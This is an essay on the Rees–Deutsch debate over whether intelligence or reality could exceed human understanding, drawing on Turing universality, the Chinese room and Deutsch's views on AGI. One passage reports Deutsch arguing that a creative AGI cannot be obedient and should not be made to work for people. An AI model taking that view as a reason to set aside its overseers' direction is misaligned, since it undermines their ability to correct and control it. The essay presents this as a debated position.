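# Can there be intelligence whose workings humans cannot understand? The argument from explicability and its limits

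## What do Martin Rees and David Deutsch disagree about?

In February 2010 the British astronomer Martin Rees suggested that some parts of reality may be beyond human understanding, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The physicist David Deutsch disagreed in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people can explain anything that has an explanation. His reply, the argument from explicability, is part of an old philosophical debate about whether human knowledge has permanent limits. It also bears on the narrower question of whether there could be minds, on other planets or in machines, whose workings humans could never understand.

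### Rees's remark and what the newspapers made of it

Rees was then Astronomer Royal and president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. In late January 2010 the Society had hosted a conference on extraterrestrial life. According to the University of St Andrews' *Life on other planets ‘a real possibility’* (2010), speakers would urge people to prepare for the consequences of meeting it. The subject was therefore topical when the magazine Prospect ran an interview with Rees on 22 February.

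In Prospect's *Cosmic man* (2010), Rees uses the chimpanzee to illustrate the limits of human brains, not to discuss aliens. The interviewer, a neuropsychologist, asks him what the limits of science are, and Rees replies that the question leads back to the limits of the brain. Human brains evolved to cope with life on the African savannah, and he sees no particular reason why they should be fit to understand reality at its deepest levels. He finds it remarkable that people have managed quantum theory and Einstein's theory of gravity. But just as a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory, he says, there may be aspects of reality "beyond the capacity of our brains". He then turns directly to the theory physicists still lack, which would unite the quantum world with gravity.

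Rees later raises a different worry, about detecting aliens. He complains that people who search for alien signals are looking for something very like themselves, with similar mathematics and technology. Aliens "could be staring us in the face and we don't recognise them". Someone could accept this and still think that humans would understand the aliens perfectly well after finding them and studying them for long enough.

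Press reports of the same day combined the two remarks. Blake's *Royal Astronomer* (2010), a story for the Telegraph, puts the aliens first and the chimpanzee last. Between them, Rees says he suspects that there is "life and intelligence out there in forms we can't conceive". That sentence is not in the Prospect interview, though he may well have said it on another occasion. Oneindia's *Aliens could be among us, says Britain's top astronomer* (2010), which takes its quotations from the Sun, and a Brahmand report that cites the Telegraph use the same order. Deutsch quotes this version, in which the order makes the chimpanzee seem to illustrate why alien minds would be inconceivable to us.

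Rees went on to make the point repeatedly in his own words, so the splice does not leave Deutsch attacking a misquotation. In June 2010 Rees gave a radio lecture titled "What we'll never know", the third in the Royal Society's *2010 Reith Lectures* (2010). That December, in *In the beginning*, an essay for the New Statesman, Rees (2010) returned to the chimpanzee, this time saying it could not understand Einstein. Rees (2014), in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, proposed that some aspects of reality might need a "post-human intellect", just as Euclidean geometry is beyond other primates. The splice did, however, blend a claim about physics with a claim about minds.

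### Deutsch's dilemma

The two men are not far apart in temper. The Prospect profile even quotes Deutsch calling Rees arguably the best all-round theoretical physicist alive. Deutsch objects to one inference, from the humble origins of the brain to a ceiling on what its owner can understand. His reply, in the third chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, takes up only a paragraph, and it works by forcing a choice on anyone who says that something exceeds the brain's capacity. Laid out in steps:

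1. Suppose that some aspect of reality is beyond the capacity of human brains, although another kind of mind could understand it.
2. What humans lack is then either speed and memory, or something different in kind.
3. If it is speed and memory, tools can supply it. Computers do this now, as pencil and paper did for centuries, and in the range of computations they can perform, brains and computers are already universal: given enough time and memory, each can carry out any computation that another computer can.
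4. If it is a difference in kind, which no machine could make good, then the claim is really that the world is not explicable.
5. To believe in a realm explicable only to superhuman minds is in effect to believe in the supernatural. Nothing would then favour that belief over an old myth such as that of Persephone, the goddess whose yearly stay in the underworld the Greeks blamed for winter.
6. So nothing explicable is beyond human understanding.

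Step 1 supposes a mind that people could not understand, which raises the question of whether they could ever recognise one. Step 2 assumes that any limit on understanding must be either one of speed and memory or a difference in kind. The mathematical theorems about what no computer or formal system can do are the natural place to look for a limit that is neither. Step 3 depends on whether understanding is only a matter of speed and memory. Machine-made results that people cannot follow test this in practice, as do attempts to explain what goes on inside present AI systems. Step 4 infers from "no human could explain it" that "it has no explanation", and step 5 infers from this that it is supernatural. Both inferences are doubtful if something can be beyond human understanding and still entirely natural, as the philosophers known as mysterians believe.

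The conclusion does not imply that science will one day be finished. Deutsch told the journalist John Horgan that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, Horgan argues that Deutsch contradicts himself by wanting the deepest mysteries solved while also wanting there to be mysteries to solve for ever. The two are consistent, because every mystery could be solved at some time without there ever being a time when all of them have been solved. Similarly, a person counting upwards will reach any number you name but will never reach a last one. Strictly speaking, Deutsch does not even need every mystery to be solved eventually, since step 6 concerns what people are able to understand, whether or not they ever do.

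Deutsch has more to prove than Rees, though. Rees says only that there *could* be aspects of reality beyond us, and he kept to "might" and "perhaps" when he answered Deutsch's book in 2017. Deutsch says that there cannot be any, so he has to rule out every possible exception, while Rees needs only one. Deutsch also has to do this by argument, because no list of past successes could rule out every exception.

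### Laws, thoughts and mechanisms

It is unclear what this is an exception to, because at least three different things might be beyond human understanding, and the spliced quotation makes them hard to tell apart.

One subject they disagree about is the laws of nature, which Rees was discussing when he brought up the chimpanzee. In the New Statesman, he writes that physicists may never understand the fundamental nature of space and time because the mathematics is too hard.

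Another is the content of a mind's thoughts, that is, what it believes, what it wants and what its messages mean. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer imagine an alien species landing on Earth with all its knowledge. Even communicating with it would be hard. Learning what it knows might proceed in stages and take generations, and some of its knowledge might not overlap with ours at all, for cultural or philosophical reasons. They add that many AI researchers expect such an intelligence to develop on Earth rather than arrive from elsewhere.

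There is also the question of whether people can understand the mechanism that produces thoughts in a brain or a machine. Rees expects people to reach limits here before they do in fundamental physics, above all with their own brains. He wonders whether any complex aggregate of atoms, living or built, can understand everything about itself. People don't necessarily understand what they build, either. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) notes that many AI systems are considered "black boxes" and that people still struggle to understand the technology fully.

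Succeeding at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Physicists have had the equations of quantum physics, which the brain obeys, for a century, but the brain is still largely a puzzle. People followed each other's thoughts for millennia before anyone knew about neurons. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, understood that it chose its moves by searching an enormous number of positions, but none of them could have retraced the whole search behind a single move.

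If some laws of physics are beyond human understanding, and an alien physicist understood one of them, then humans could not fully understand that physicist's mind. A chimpanzee in a lecture hall cannot understand quantum theory or the lecturer's mind, for the same reason. But a mind could also be impenetrable to people who knew all the basic laws of the universe, for instance because its workings were too intricate. Showing that humans can understand physics would therefore not be enough to show that they can understand every mind.

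### Explanation, prediction and understanding

Much of the dispute turns on three words that everyday speech uses loosely.

An explanation is an account of what is there, what it does, and how and why. In *The Reach of Explanations*, the opening chapter of his book, Deutsch (2011) starts with the night sky, which looks to the naked eye like a few thousand glowing dots. An astronomer explains the dots as stars, spheres of hot gas millions of kilometres across and light years away. Deutsch says a good explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that nobody could change its details without spoiling its account of what it explains.

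A prediction states only what an observer will find, so it can be perfectly accurate and explain nothing. In a 2014 essay, Rees imagines a "hypercomputer" that could solve the basic equation of quantum theory for every atom in a breaking wave. Its output would predict what the wave will do but would not explain, in the sense scientists care about, why waves break. Mathematicians who study breaking waves do not care that water is H2O. They treat it as a continuous fluid and use concepts such as viscosity and turbulence, which do not apply to single atoms.

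People understand something when they have an explanation of it that they can apply to new cases and use to say what would have happened had things been different. They can understand it even if nobody can observe it. In *What are the limits of human understanding*, Rees points out that physicists believe what Einstein's theory implies about the insides of black holes, which nobody can observe, because the theory has passed many tests elsewhere.

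In *The end of science?* (2020), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis distinguish two senses of "understanding". Representational access is having an accurate theory of something, and imaginative understanding is an intuitive grasp of that theory. Their simplest example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can work out how many faces, edges and corners it has and describe its symmetries, but it is doubtful that any of them can picture it the way everybody can picture a cube. A more famous example is quantum mechanics. Its predictions are extremely accurate, yet the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it.

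By "understanding", Rees seems to mean roughly what Deutsch means, which is having an explanation that people can think with. In the Prospect interview, Rees says that we *can* understand the quantum world, though he calls it spooky and counter-intuitive, so he doesn't consider a theory beyond us merely because it feels strange. He doesn't count correct output as understanding either, since by 2014 he is insisting that people may not be able to grasp what a computer can compute. The two therefore really disagree, whereas both could have been right if Rees had meant intuition and Deutsch had meant theory.

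### Four senses of "cannot understand"

"Cannot" is as slippery as "understand". It has at least four senses here, which differ in what it would take to remove the limit.

| Who cannot understand it | Example | What would remove the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | What stars are made of, before astronomers could read starlight | More knowledge |
| No single unaided brain | The Earth's climate | Computers, mathematics, colleagues |
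| Humanity, with all the tools it will ever have | The path of every atom in a breaking wave | More time and memory than people will ever command |
| Any human-like mind, whatever its tools | Consciousness, if the philosopher Colin McGinn is right | Only a different kind of mind |

The study of stars shows why it is risky to say "never" too soon. As the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy (2016) said in an Oxford lecture, we don't need to visit a star to learn what it is made of, because we can find out from the light that reaches us every night. It once seemed that we would have to go there.

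The limits of a single brain matter little to this dispute. No scientist could model the climate in their head, and Boudry and colleagues think that probably no one person understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle found by a vast collaboration. But the scientific community as a whole does understand the discovery.

Something is beyond understanding *in practice* when people fail to understand it because they lack time, memory, tools or knowledge. This covers the first three rows of the table, including the atoms in the wave, where the lack is permanent. Something is beyond understanding *in principle* when humans could not understand it whatever time, tools and knowledge they had. Only the last row is of this kind. McGinn's claim about consciousness is the best-known candidate, but it is contested, and there is no agreed example.

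So a problem could stay unsolved for ever and still be solvable in principle. Boudry and colleagues suspect that if science does stall, it will be more like sinking into a swamp than hitting a wall, because each further step will take more effort but none will become impossible. Humanity could stay stuck until the sun dies. Deutsch could grant all of that and keep his conclusion, because the obstacle would be a shortage of resources and not a difference in kind.

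The synopsis on the University of Oxford's page for Rees's *Romanes Lecture* (2011) refers to concepts that human brains "(even computer-aided) can't grasp". Deutsch says there can be no such concepts. The mention of computers matters because Rees's talk of the savannah might otherwise suggest that he means only the unaided brain, and pencil and paper would be enough to answer that claim. Examples of what people fail to understand today, however many, would not settle the disagreement.

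## If brains and computers are universal, is understanding only a matter of speed and memory?

Deutsch's case against Rees relies on brains and computers being universal, so that tools can make up for whatever people lack in speed and memory. "Universal" here has an exact meaning, which comes from a paper that the British mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936, before electronic computers existed.

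### How one machine can do the work of all the others

Turing began with a clerk doing sums on squared paper. The clerk looks at one square at a time, remembers what stage of the job he has reached, and follows rules. Turing reduced this to a machine with a long tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, a small number of internal states, and a table of rules. Under a typical rule, if the machine is in state A and reads a stroke, it leaves the stroke in place, moves one square right and stays in state A.

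A machine needs only three states to add. Suppose the tape holds three strokes, a blank and two more strokes, and the head starts at the left. In state A it moves right until it meets the blank, fills it with a stroke and switches to state B. In state B it moves right until it runs out of strokes, then steps back one square and switches to state C. In state C it erases the stroke it is on and stops, leaving five strokes. The same table of rules adds any two numbers, but multiplying them requires a machine with a different table.

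Turing noticed that a table of rules is itself only a string of symbols, so someone could write it on a tape for another machine to read. His universal machine works like this:

1. Someone writes on its tape the coded rules of the machine it is to imitate, followed by that machine's own starting tape.
2. The universal machine notes, on a spare stretch of tape, which state the imitated machine is in and which square it is reading.
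3. It searches the coded rules for the one that fits that state and that symbol.
4. It does what the rule says, then updates its notes.
5. It goes back to the search, and carries on until the imitated machine would have stopped.

The universal machine's own rules never change. It adds when given the adding table and plays chess when given a chess program. The imitation is slow and uses a lot of tape, but it can fail only by running out of time or tape. The machine can therefore do whatever any other machine of its kind can do, though there are well-defined questions that no computer can answer.

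To apply this to brains, Deutsch also needs the premise that a universal machine can imitate any physical object. Here he can draw on his own work as a founder of quantum computing. In *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), a podcast by the investor Naval Ravikant, he says he has proved that if quantum theory is true, then Turing's conjecture holds in physics. A computer with enough time and memory could then do anything a brain does. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he argues that people also have the full power of a universal machine, because they can act one out by mental arithmetic.

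### The chicken and the alien

In *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), the writer and podcaster Sam Harris asks Deutsch about an alien who comes to Earth to teach us everything there is to know. Harris asks whether the alien might get no further with us than Deutsch would if he tried to teach quantum computation to a chicken.

Deutsch replies that there is only one way to process information, Turing's. Every brain and every computer, including any built in the future, has the same repertoire, apart from differences in memory and speed. So if the chicken cannot learn, its neurons are too slow, its memory is too small or it lacks the right knowledge. He doubts that speed is the problem, because a chicken's neurons are not very different from ours. But the chicken certainly has too little memory, and it doesn't know how to learn a language or what an explanation is.

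The alien may have far more speed and memory than people do, but they have been adding to their own for thousands of years. Language lets several people work on one problem, writing stores what they find, and computers now do some of the work. Deutsch supposes the alien's lesson takes up a terabyte and a brain holds only about a hundred gigabytes. In that case, people could enlarge their brains with implants, which no law of physics forbids.

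In Patel's *David Deutsch*, a 2022 podcast interview, Deutsch attributes to Rees the idea that an alien's brain might have special circuits for concepts ours cannot form. Deutsch answers that any such circuit must be a computer. Someone might be born without the part of the brain that produces mathematical insight. That part would have interacted with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job, and the person would then have the insight.

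As a claim about hardware, this is hard to fault, but adding speed or memory does not supply knowledge. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a 2023 podcast discussion, Deutsch himself says that a universal machine mainly lacks knowledge, since it comes with almost none built in. So even on his account, understanding requires the right program as well as speed and memory, and he has to show that humans already have a program that can understand every explanation there is.

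### Computing without comprehending

In his 2017 reply to Deutsch's book, Rees accepted the point about computation but denied that it settled the matter. He said that being able to compute something is not the same as comprehending it. His example was the Mandelbrot set, a pattern produced by a short recipe. To test a number, you start from zero, then repeatedly square the result and add the number. If the results stay small for ever, the number belongs to the set. Testing −1 gives 0, −1, 0, −1 and so on, so it belongs. Testing 1 gives 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and ever larger results, so it does not.

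The full recipe uses complex numbers, which correspond to points on a plane, so a computer can colour in the points that belong to the set. The coloured points form a heart shape with discs attached to it. Magnifying the edge keeps revealing new spirals and tiny copies of the whole shape. A few lines of code can draw it, but Rees says nobody who saw only the code could picture the shape as they picture a square or a circle.

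Rees's point is stronger than the Mandelbrot set example. Picturing a shape is only imaginative understanding, which Rees does not usually ask for. Mathematicians have proved that the set is all in one piece, and they can explain why the tiny copies appear. But they did this by inventing new mathematics, and running the recipe a billion more times would not have given them a proof.

Deutsch draws the same distinction in his own field. Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer find one item in an unsorted list of a million in roughly a thousand steps. He tells Sana's interviewers that he can work through the algorithm line by line and prove that it works, but that he has no intuition of why. He also calls adding 357 to 753 in his head "mindless". So he does not think that carrying out a computation is the same as understanding it.

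A person could in principle carry out a language model's computation without understanding it. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. To produce one word, it multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. A person doing these by hand at one a second, without sleep, would need about 6,300 years. The result would be a number that picks out an entry in a word list. The person need not know what the word means, or even that the arithmetic had anything to do with language.

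If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work perfectly, time would no longer be the obstacle. Each person would do 25 operations, and together they would produce a word every 25 seconds. But nobody would know why that word came out. To explain it, someone would have to say what in the preceding text led to it, and which word would have come out if the text had been different.

None of this proves that such an explanation is out of reach. Deutsch could say that the eight billion lack knowledge and should look for it. But they cannot gain that knowledge just by running the program, so being able to run any program does not mean being able to understand any mind.

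### Who understands in the Chinese room?

The American philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back other shapes. The people outside read these as answers as good as a native speaker's, but the man has no idea what any of it means. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing the man lacks, so running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

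A popular reply to Searle is that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Some defenders of the reply accept this and say that his head would then contain two minds, only one of which understands Chinese.

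Deutsch thinks that a person is a program, and tells Pinker, "I am a computer program," so he has to side with Searle's critics. But their reply does not give him what he needs against Rees. Suppose an alien hands over the complete program of its own mind, and a human runs it with pencil and paper over millions of years. The human would not understand what the alien knows, whether or not Searle is right. If he is right, nothing there understands it. If his critics are right, something does, but it is in effect the alien, copied onto paper.

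Even a very simple machine can be universal. In 1962 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a universal machine with seven internal states and four symbols. With enough tape, it could run the alien's mind as well as the human could, but no one would say that those seven states understood anything.

Deutsch likes a remark attributed to Einstein, that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. That is true, but Einstein, unlike the man in the room, read back what he had written, understood it and used it in his next thought. Tools extend a person's understanding when they give results in a form the person can think with, and universality alone does not ensure this.

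### From universal computer to universal explainer

Deutsch thinks that understanding requires the right program as well as a universal computer, though his one paragraph against Rees can read as if any universal computer could understand anything. He tells Walker and Pinker that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, and says elsewhere that a brain, a chess engine and a language model are all on the same level in terms of hardware. He thinks people differ from these machines because they run a program that makes them *universal explainers*, able to create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all, though no one yet knows how that program works.

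Deutsch argues that people need creativity to be universal explainers, and by creativity he means the ability to guess at new explanations and criticise them. He compares it with evolution, which changes living things in small steps, each of which has to produce something that survives. Evolution will never produce a system for deflecting asteroids, because asteroids strike so rarely that half a system would be no use. An engineer can think of the whole system at once. She can also consider making aeroplane wings out of paper and reject the idea before building anything. Deutsch tells Naval that people are universal in the sense that they can reach any idea and ask whether it is a good one.

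People also need a language that can express any explanation. If an explanation depended on a concept that no human word, diagram or equation could express, people could never guess it. Human languages do grow, though, because people coin words when they need them, and one new word can stand for a long chain of older ideas. Universality also helps a little, because whatever a physical mind knows is information, and anyone can write information down as a string of symbols. But the man in the Chinese room thought experiment has the strings and still doesn't understand what they mean.

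The best evidence that people have all this is that human thought now reaches far beyond its original use. Deutsch suggests that creativity evolved so that people could work out what others were doing and why, and so pick up their customs. Much later the same ability turned out to work on atoms and stars, so it looks general. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he adds that small changes have made other limited systems universal. For example, some ancient ways of writing numbers ran out of symbols for large ones, but ten digits whose value depends on their place can express any whole number.

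The comparison with numbers also shows that a system is universal only over some range. A notation that can express every whole number may not be able to express every fraction, let alone the square root of two. Mathematicians can say exactly what the range is for computation, but nobody can do this for "all explanations". When Naval's co-host Brett Hall brings up a supposed proof that AI can't be superintelligent, Deutsch replies, "You can't prove something about something that you can't define." That must apply to universal explainers too, since he thinks that they and artificial minds would run the same kind of program.

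He would probably not be troubled by this, because he regards all knowledge as conjecture. But it is also reasonable to conjecture that people are explainers with a very long but limited reach, and every success so far fits that just as well. His objection to this rival conjecture is that it amounts to believing in the supernatural, so he has to support his claim about explainers with the conclusion it was meant to help establish.

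Differences between people are another difficulty. Patel cites a survey that put 21 to 24 per cent of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, unable to do things like total a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answers that so many people cannot all have defective hardware, so they must lack the right programs. Hall says that he would like to speak Mandarin and that nothing in his brain prevents it, but that he will never want to enough to learn it. Patel objects that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that the hardware matters. Deutsch thinks some unknown trait might lead different parents to treat both twins alike.

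Deutsch doesn't need to deny that genes influence intelligence, only that there is a ceiling on what a person can understand. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, is convinced that genes influence almost every mental trait anyone has measured. But he points out that the studies of these traits measure differences *between* people, so we can't learn anything from them about the intelligence of any one person. Genes could make some people slower to learn without putting any idea permanently beyond them.

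Harris imagines that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ over 100 and that no descendant of the survivors ever scored higher. He argues that nobody would then have discovered computation, and people would have been closed to everything that followed from it. Deutsch replies that this nightmare has already happened, because for almost all of human existence people had the capacity to do science but their cultures suppressed it. His reply is a good reason not to assume that people who fail to understand something couldn't have understood it. But it also makes his theory hard to test, because he can blame culture for any such failure, and by his own standard a good explanation should be hard to adjust.

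### Does it matter that brains are finite?

Turing gave his universal machine an endless tape. No brain or computer has one, so strictly speaking nothing real is a universal machine. Deutsch concedes this to Pinker, saying that the computer he is speaking through is only a very good approximation because its memory is finite and it will one day break down. But for the task at hand, it behaves exactly as a universal machine would. A person with a pad of paper is in the same position and can get another pad when the first is full.

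If storage is the only worry, this answer is good enough. Even if the universe didn't hold enough paper, the result would be beyond understanding only in practice, which Deutsch's argument allows. A more serious worry is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. A Turing machine reads one square at a time, and this doesn't limit what it can compute. But if a proof were a million lines long and nobody could shorten or summarise it, people could check every line and still not see why the theorem is true.

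People usually get around the limit on how much they can hold in mind by grouping things together. A beginner at chess sees three separate pieces where an experienced player sees a pin. No one knows whether every explanation can be broken into groups small enough for a person to hold in mind. If so, paper supplies all the extra memory people need. Otherwise, people would have to be able to hold more in mind at once to understand some explanations.

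In the Sana interview, Gustav Söderström, the co-president of Spotify, comes close to raising this question when he asks Deutsch whether his view means that everything can be reduced to a few dimensions, so that small brains can cope. Deutsch says no, because pencil and paper or a computer solves the problem. That answer is too quick, for the same reason as in the Chinese room. Implants would be a better answer, since they could enlarge what a person can hold in mind, but then it is no longer obvious who understands.

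### The chimpanzee on the operating table

Rees's comparison was with a chimpanzee. Deutsch concedes to Harris that a chimpanzee's brain is not that much smaller than ours and could probably hold the knowledge of how to learn a language, though putting it there would take "some sort of nanosurgery". He tells Patel that surgeons would have to make intricate changes to the ape's neurons to transfer the program from a human mind. The ape would have less memory than we do, he says, but people rarely use all of theirs. During the interview, for example, he isn't using what he knows about driving or playing the piano. He thinks the operation would be highly immoral because it would deliberately create a person inside inadequate hardware.

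Deutsch agrees that chimpanzees as they are cannot understand quantum theory, but says that rebuilt chimpanzees could. Someone on Rees's side can say the same about us. Humans as they are may be unable to understand some things, but surgeons could turn them into beings with the post-human intellect that Rees talks about. If "humans can understand it" includes understanding by any being that someone could make from a human, Deutsch and Rees no longer disagree.

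For there to be any disagreement left, Deutsch has to mean people who still have a human program, with tools and perhaps some extra memory. He can point out that a chimpanzee, unlike these people, can't even begin to enlarge its own mind, because someone else has to install the program. People can choose to learn a new branch of mathematics or get a memory implant, knowing why they want it, and they are still themselves afterwards. Five-year-olds can't follow physics, but no one concludes that it is beyond human understanding, because they can grow into people who do. Gradual enlargement might be a continuation of that growth.

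Replacing a person's way of thinking with an alien's would be different. The alien's program would then run in a human brain instead of on paper, and whoever understood would not be the person who had the operation.

It therefore matters a great deal whether people can get everywhere by the gradual route. They can if the human program is already fully general, but not if there is another jump above us like the one between chimpanzees and us. The chimpanzee example doesn't help Deutsch here, because a chimpanzee's brain has nearly adequate hardware but lacks the crucial program, and the chimpanzee has no way of noticing that it is missing.

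### Would a true AI be one of us?

Deutsch applies the same reasoning to machines. He holds that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program capable of every kind of thinking that people can do, would be a universal explainer and therefore a person. It might write programs better than itself, but he tells Harris that these would not be "qualitatively any different from us". They could surpass us only in speed, memory or knowledge. In his book he is more cautious, calling it a guess that every such AI would be a general-purpose explainer and allowing that there could conceivably be levels in between.

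Because AGIs would be people, Deutsch thinks that they should have rights and that forcing them to work for us would be slavery. He tells Pinker that a creative machine can't also be an obedient one, since nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will call for. In 1900 nobody would have guessed that the properties of the uranium atom mattered for generating electricity, and a machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepts that an AGI's knowledge must be open-ended but asks why its goals must be. Deutsch replies that it would have to choose between lines of research, and would need values it could revise. Pinker isn't persuaded, and would rather build AIs as tools. Even if Pinker is right that an AGI's goals could be very unlike ours, people might still be able to understand it, because minds can share a range of possible explanations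 without sharing aims.

Harris worries that the new minds might be no cleverer than we are but think a million times faster, getting through about 20,000 years of thought every week. Deutsch replies that before they were 20,000 years ahead they would be one year ahead, and at that point they would want to take us along. We could also use the same fast hardware. But at a million times our speed, they would do a year of thinking in about half a minute, which would leave us little time to catch up. Deutsch answers that slower versions would come first, along with the technology for speeding up our own brains. Harris then asks what would happen if it were easier to build a superhuman AI than to connect one to a brain. Deutsch finds that a bit implausible, but he agrees that no deep principle rules out things going badly. People might therefore fall hopelessly behind such minds in practice, even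 if they could understand them in principle.

He did not think the AI models of 2025 were minds of this kind. In the Sana interview that September, he said language models had perhaps doubled his writing speed, and he expected them to accelerate progress as printing and the internet had. But he called their direction "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. He said a sign of AGI would be a book or paper with a theory of what general intelligence is, rather than anything a machine did.

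Deutsch gave a different answer the same month to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in a conversation that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025. Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it had chosen that problem. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch accepted that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

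Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* objects that a model might manage this without being good at much else. The uranium example suggests Deutsch would reply that such a deep problem may require knowledge from anywhere. But he seems to care more about who chooses the problem. He says human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", so a model that solved a problem set by someone else would not pass, however hard the problem was. His view of the risks had not changed by February 2026, when the host of *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* was still asking him why he believed AGIs would be no more dangerous than humans.

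Deutsch's answer to Altman is in tension with what he told Sana. A machine could pass Altman's test before anyone had a theory of how general intelligence works. Deutsch would then have to accept that the machine was a person, even though nobody could explain how it thought.

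## Is something that no human could explain therefore supernatural?

The other half of Deutsch's dilemma concerns things that another kind of mind could understand but no human could, even with tools. His answer, that to believe in such things amounts to believing in the supernatural, contains three claims:

1. If no human could explain something, whatever tools they had, then it has no explanation.
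2. If something has no explanation, it is supernatural.
3. Nobody has more reason to believe in a supernatural realm of this sort than in the Greek gods.

Deutsch has most to say about the Greek gods, and his case against them is a good one.

### Persephone and the tilted Earth

In the myth, Hades, the god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, the goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter, the goddess of agriculture, negotiates her release. But under the contract Persephone has to marry Hades and eat a magic seed that compels her to visit him once a year. Whenever Persephone is away, Demeter is sad and makes the world so cold that nothing grows.

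Deutsch objects to the Greek myth of winter because almost every detail could be different. Perhaps Persephone escaped, and goes back each spring to take revenge on Hades by cooling his caverns, which drives hot air up into our world and makes summer. That accounts for the seasons just as well, although it is nearly the opposite story. Norse storytellers blamed winter on the defeats of Freyr, their god of spring, in his endless war with the cold. Deutsch accepts that the Greek myth can be tested. If Demeter's sadness causes winter, then winter must come everywhere at once, and any Greek who had visited Australia could have refuted that. But a Greek who heard about Australia could have kept the original myth by adding that the warmth Demeter banishes has to go somewhere, so it goes south.

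The explanation of the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis shows what Deutsch means by "hard to vary". The northern hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and the southern hemisphere for the other half. The sun's rays strike the ground more directly in the hemisphere leaning towards it, and so heat it more. The moon could not replace the sun in this explanation, because the moon's position in the sky does not repeat once a year and the warming comes from the sun's heat. If both hemispheres had the same seasons at the same time, no small change would have saved the theory.

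A theory like this also applies in places its originators have never been. Deutsch imagines the Greek astronomer Aristarchus, who knew nothing of the world south of Ethiopia, working out from the tilt of the Earth's axis that the seasons must be reversed far enough south. Suppose Aristarchus disliked this conclusion and decided that the theory held only in the known world, and that everywhere else the seasons kept the same dates as at home. He would then lose his explanation of the seasons at home too, and be left with a rule of thumb about dates. Deutsch could object to Rees in the same way, because claiming that explanations stop working beyond some border may also undermine the explanations on our side of it.

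### Blaming the superhumans

Deutsch thinks that nature poses the same kind of problem as a conjuring trick. An audience can correctly predict every night that the woman the conjurer saws in half will walk back on stage unharmed, without knowing how the trick works. Deutsch says such a regularity always has an explanation, whether or not anyone knows it, and that to deny this is to say, "That's not conjuring, it's actual magic." In *A new way to explain explanation*, a 2009 TED talk, he says that people who claim a statistical trend will continue, but give no hard-to-vary account of its cause, might as well say that a wizard did it.

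Deutsch is right that a realm only superhumans could understand explains nothing, and that anyone who accepted it as an explanation would have no grounds for rejecting any myth. Suppose a village well runs dry every seventh year, and someone says that only a superhuman mind could explain why. If the villagers ask why it happens every seven years and not every six, he can only reply that they wouldn't understand, and he could give the same reply whatever the well did. Even the Persephone myth is better than this, because it implies that winter comes everywhere at the same time, which Australia's seasons refute.

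But Rees merely allows that an incomprehensible realm may exist. He doesn't use it to explain anything, so he has no version to defend, whereas someone who uses such a realm to explain a dry well has to say why their version is better than countless others.

Deutsch could answer with his test from *The Beginning of Infinity*, that people should conclude that a thing is real if, and only if, it figures in their best explanation of something. An incomprehensible realm never will, so nobody should conclude that there is one. That is fair, but Rees doesn't, and a thing can fail the test and still be real. Nuclear reactions make the stars shine, but in 1850 they figured in nobody's explanation of anything. In the TED talk, Deutsch says the first clue came in 1899, from the study of radioactivity. An astronomer in 1850 had no reason to believe in nuclear reactions, but would have been wrong to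 deny that they could exist.

In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, Horgan calls Rees's view more scientific than Deutsch's because natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes or protein folding. This is rather weak evidence for a limit, since people have come to understand a good deal about both. But it is an ordinary inference from what biologists know about animals, and other animals do have limits, so it has nothing in common with the magic seed.

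### When someone else has the explanation

Deutsch also has to show that if no human could explain something, it has no explanation. This looks impossible, because he starts by assuming that some other kind of mind does understand the thing, and that mind therefore has an explanation. He can conclude that the world is inexplicable only if "explicable" means "explicable to humans", which assumes what he set out to prove.

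Something that no human could explain might still be natural. Chimpanzees cannot explain the tides, but it does not follow that the tides are supernatural or have no explanation. We would be in the chimpanzees' position with anything that no human could explain.

Deutsch's best reply is that the comparison is unfair because chimpanzees, unlike people, don't explain anything. He may be right that people are universal explainers. But his argument then depends on that claim, and the appeal to the supernatural adds only an unflattering name for the view that people are not universal explainers.

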